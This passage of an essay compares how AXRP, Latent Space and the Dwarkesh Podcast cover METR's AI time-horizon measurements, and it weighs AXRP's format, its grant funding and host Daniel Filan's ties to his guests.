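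The scores have risen fast. METR published a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the guest of episode 7.5 and by then at METR, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

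In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The scores people mention in the interviews below are therefore well out of date.

### Two interviews about the chart

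In *47*, Filan (2026) talks for 1 hour and 47 minutes with David Rein, who co-wrote the paper behind the chart. The episode came out on 2 January 2026. Eight weeks later, another METR researcher, Joel Becker, appeared on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in *METR's Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals, Threat Models* (2026). The free version of that episode lasts 56 minutes.

Both shows have technical audiences, so this comparison is about the research format rather than popularity. It is imperfect because Filan recorded his interview in late September 2025, while the Latent Space hosts, who go by Alessio and swyx, apparently recorded theirs in January, since they discuss bets on which company will have the best model at the end of that month. Opus 4.5 came out in between, and they ask about it.

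Filan spends almost an hour on method before he turns to METR's purpose. Alessio and swyx begin with the purpose and spend about 11 minutes on the chart. They then discuss whether AI makes programmers faster, how slower growth in computing power would affect progress, and how Becker became the most profitable trader on a prediction market.

Alessio asks how METR chose its tasks, because they "all seem arbitrary". Becker says METR wanted economically valuable work related to the dangers it studies, but practical limits also affected the choice. It helps if a computer can grade the results, and a skilled person who is new to the project must be able to do the task from the instructions alone. Much real work doesn't meet that requirement because people rely on what they already know about a project.

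Filan asks whose completion time counts, and Rein explains that METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3 hours and 40 minutes, but the geometric mean is about two and a half hours because the slowest person has less influence on it.

Filan worries that measuring tasks by their length hides differences in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but the equation seems harder. Rein replies that METR leaves out expertise on purpose. Models can already answer questions that very few people can, yet they do badly on ordinary errands, and he hopes that task length captures something closer to the ability to act over many steps.

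They also discuss why METR doesn't use the share of people who succeed at a task. Rein says this share would depend heavily on who attempted the task. Filan suggests the choice of people is "similarly load-bearing" for time horizons. Rein is not so sure, because a success shows that someone can do the task in a certain time, while a failure may only mean the person got bored or had never used a particular tool. People might even abandon hard tasks and look for easier ones because METR pays bonuses for success.

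Later work suggests that Filan's question was important. ErnestScribbler (2026) reports in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changes by less than 10%, so METR's main result still holds. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

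Even an hour-long discussion of method leaves things out. Neither interview covers the finding in Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

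Latent Space deals better with the most common misunderstanding of the chart, which is that its hours measure how long the models work. They measure how long the tasks take humans, and Becker says the chart would be easier to explain if people imagined the models finishing every task in zero minutes. On AXRP, Rein mentions early on that the times are for people, but he and Filan never discuss the misreading. One of the paper's main authors put it first in a list of clarifications written for METR (2026) in January.

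### What the two guests say about self-improvement

METR studies these abilities largely because AI systems might one day do most of the work of improving AI. Filan asks how he could use a time horizon to tell when that is about to happen. Rein has only a rough guide. He says METR would be much more concerned at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. His colleague Becker tells Latent Space that he would find even a horizon of a year ambiguous. Only someone who heard both interviews would notice this large difference.

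Filan then presses Rein on what the tasks leave out. He says that if self-improvement required five skills, an AI with four would be very different from one with all five, and asks whether the tasks are "covering all the bases" or only some. Rein calls this a "pretty legit concern". Filan suggests checking whether results on four fifths of the tasks predict results on the rest. Rein replies that the remaining tasks would have to be systematically different from the others, and that METR had not done this.

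Becker makes a similar point on Latent Space without much prompting. Automating 90% of AI research would not be enough, he says, because somebody still has to fix broken chips and call the water company when a data centre's cooling fails. The host swyx adds the criticism that a single number doesn't show which abilities are missing, and asks for a list of the ten that matter. Becker expects that an eleventh would turn out to matter too.

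METR's November 2026 update gives this worry some support. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Latent Space covers the practical consequences better. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. Alessio asks whether METR should repeat the trial with newer models. Becker says this has become difficult because programmers now avoid submitting tasks they might have to do without AI, and they often work on several tasks at once. He also argues that halving the growth in computing power could halve the growth in time horizons if better algorithms depend on experiments that need a lot of computing power.

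Filan explains more as he goes. He asks how GPT-2, which could only continue a text, could attempt a task, and he says that 8 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are about six Bibles' worth of text. Alessio and swyx assume that their listeners use AI coding tools every day, and they mention Cursor, Codex and Claude Code without explaining them.

Other podcasts also discuss method in detail. Rein also appeared with Beth Barnes on Machine Learning Street Talk to discuss whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Becker and METR's president, Chris Painter, explained the chart to a finance audience in Bloomberg's *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Odd Lots.

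### The Dwarkesh Podcast

Dwarkesh Patel's show has a much larger audience. Mercury, a financial company that sponsors it, says it has over one million YouTube subscribers. His guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the historian Sarah Paine. The interviews are as long as Filan's. Musk's lasts 2 hours 49 minutes, and the one with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lasts 2 hours 22 minutes.

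Patel also prepares thoroughly. He spends about a week on each interview, according to *How I prep for interviews* (Patel, 2026) on Mercury's website. He makes flashcards, and before interviewing an AI researcher he may program the relevant algorithms himself. While preparing to interview Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, he realised after days of reading that he did not understand how a reward from the outside world could determine which of a neural network's internal settings to change.

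The shows differ more in what the preparation is for. When Patel interviews a scientist or a historian, he reads the guest's papers and books, much as Filan would. But he says many of his AI interviews are exciting because there is no textbook on the subject. His example is Ilya Sutskever, whose company has not revealed what it is working on. Patel says the interview would be less interesting if he could find out beforehand.

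Filan's guests have usually published the work they come to discuss. This makes AXRP less newsworthy, but listeners can check what a guest says against the paper, which they can't do when Sutskever describes a secret project.

Podcasts with bigger audiences do not always explain more. Filan often stops to explain things on AXRP, but after one technical episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, listeners wrote their own blog posts and flashcards to explain ideas that Patel and his guests had, in his words, "just kind of passed over". A reader's comment on the podcast's website quotes a complaint, apparently Patel's own, that stopping to explain things for the audience is "annoying and patronizing".

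| | AXRP | Latent Space | Dwarkesh Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | Researchers whose work bears on x-risk | AI researchers and engineers | Company heads, scientists, historians |
| Subject of an interview | Usually a paper or a line of research | The guest's work and its use to engineers | A person's views or a whole field |
| Assumed knowledge | Some machine learning | Everyday use of AI coding tools | Varies widely by guest |
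| Income | Grants and donations | Paid subscriptions | Sponsors, including Mercury and Jane Street |
| Transcript | Edited, with links to papers | Timestamped, with many errors | Linked from the episode notes |

Sponsors bring in money for Patel but also take up his time. In an earlier update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he listed selling and recording adverts among the jobs that kept him from reading, and said that less than half of that week's tasks involved reading or writing. Episode 47 of AXRP has no adverts apart from Filan's requests for donations.

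The transcripts differ in quality too. The Latent Space transcript often has "Meter" or "meta" for METR, and it has "philanthropic" where Becker almost certainly said "Anthropic", in his estimate of how much of 2025 (45%) the company's models led the field. A reader who knows the field can work this out, but a newcomer might not.

### The same host with a different brief

AXRP's host, Filan, has also run *The Filan Cabinet* since 2022, and comparing the two podcasts helps to distinguish his own habits from AXRP's format. Episodes of *The Filan Cabinet* have covered Mormonism, Objectivism and bacteria that might prevent tooth decay. Some are about AI, including one on whether to pause its development.

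Filan's aim has stayed much the same. In the podcast's description, he says he wants to clarify "how the guest understands that topic", which would also describe his questions to Rein. But he does less research for these interviews and doesn't release transcripts. So his interest in how guests think seems to be personal, while the close reading and edited transcripts are specific to AXRP.

*The Filan Cabinet*'s lighter format has not led to more episodes. It had 18 by December 2025, including a travelogue about Seattle, while AXRP released 36 interviews over the same three years. Preparation and transcripts therefore can't be the only limits on how much Filan publishes. AXRP has grant funding, and he may care about it more.

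### Why a fund paid for the podcast

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Filan $5,280 in 2021 for audio editing, transcription and recording space. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund at the time, supports AXRP's format by arguing that informal conversation can show better than published work why researchers chose a project and how confident they are in its conclusions.

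In episode 47, for example, Rein gives an answer that few researchers would write in a paper. Filan asks whether progress is speeding up beyond a steady exponential trend. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019, but every four months from 2024. Rein says that fitting two trends to 10 or 15 data points is "all kind of, I don't know, BS or something", and that his best guess, with very low confidence, is that the four-month trend will continue.

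He then works out that a four-month trend would mean four hours by the end of 2025, eight by spring 2026 and 16 by autumn. Opus 4.5 slightly exceeded the first figure, and Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in March. Rein was right to doubt the slower trend and, if anything, was too cautious.

Bergal's own evidence was weaker. She sometimes understood research better from talks than from papers, and at least one AXRP listener had had the same experience. Each episode had between 200 and 400 downloads in early March 2021. According to one guide, that was in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts, though Bergal called this a "pretty dubious measure" and thought it was too early to judge the show.

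AXRP was about ten weeks old at the time, so those figures can't be used to estimate its audience in 2026. Downloads also can't show whether anyone understood the research better, which was the point of the grant. A better test would be to give some people a paper and others the interview about it, then ask both groups about the results and how certain they are.

The argument also applies to other podcasts. Becker admits on Latent Space that he had believed in the seven-month trend and that Opus 4.5 counted against it. He revealed his confidence in informal conversation, as Rein had, and in about half the time. AXRP mostly adds detail about method, along with an edited text that other researchers can quote.

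### Who can follow it, and how independent it is

AXRP's episodes are too long and technical for many people who might want to learn about AI risk. Episode 47 is one of the easier ones, with concrete examples in its first ten minutes, but a newcomer could still learn what a time horizon is much faster from METR's own FAQ. Someone who starts with episode 49, which includes proofs about computer programs, may not get far.

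Chapters and transcripts make it easier to skip the hard parts, but they don't make those parts simpler. A stronger defense of AXRP's length and difficulty is that newcomers can listen to other podcasts, such as Odd Lots. A researcher who wants to know why METR ignores failed attempts has far fewer alternatives, and a shorter or simpler AXRP would probably lose that discussion first.

Filan's closeness to his guests, including fellow CHAI researchers and METR staff, is harder to dismiss. The transcript of episode 47 identifies Rein as a METR researcher but doesn't mention any connection between Filan and METR.

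Filan may have had no tie to METR to mention when he and Rein recorded the episode. The METR staff page that listed him a month after the release gives no starting date, and in the interview he talks about METR as an outsider would, telling Rein what he thinks the organisation is trying to do. But if he had joined, or agreed to join, by the time the episode came out, he should have added a note, as he did about MATS in 2024.

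The ties also involve funding. Two of the fund's managers, Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka, did not vote on Filan's grant. Their reasons aren't in the report, but Gleave had been the guest on episode 1. The same round of grants included $42,000 for a Joel Becker who was studying for a PhD in economics, very probably the Becker who later appeared on Latent Space. In a field this small, it would be hard to find an expert interviewer with no links to the guests.

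Filan still disagrees with his guests despite those links. He challenged Rein on whose times to count and on the missing skills, as he had challenged Ziegler's reasons for not training an AI attacker and Salib's faith in contract law. An interviewer from outside the field might not have known enough to raise these points.

However, these disagreements are about whether the work achieves its own aims. When Rein explains that METR is worried about AI rapidly improving itself, Filan asks whether METR is trying to forecast this or only to detect it. He does not ask whether the worry is reasonable, or what a sceptic would say. A listener who doubts that AI poses an existential risk will hear good questions about the measurements but very few about why METR makes them.
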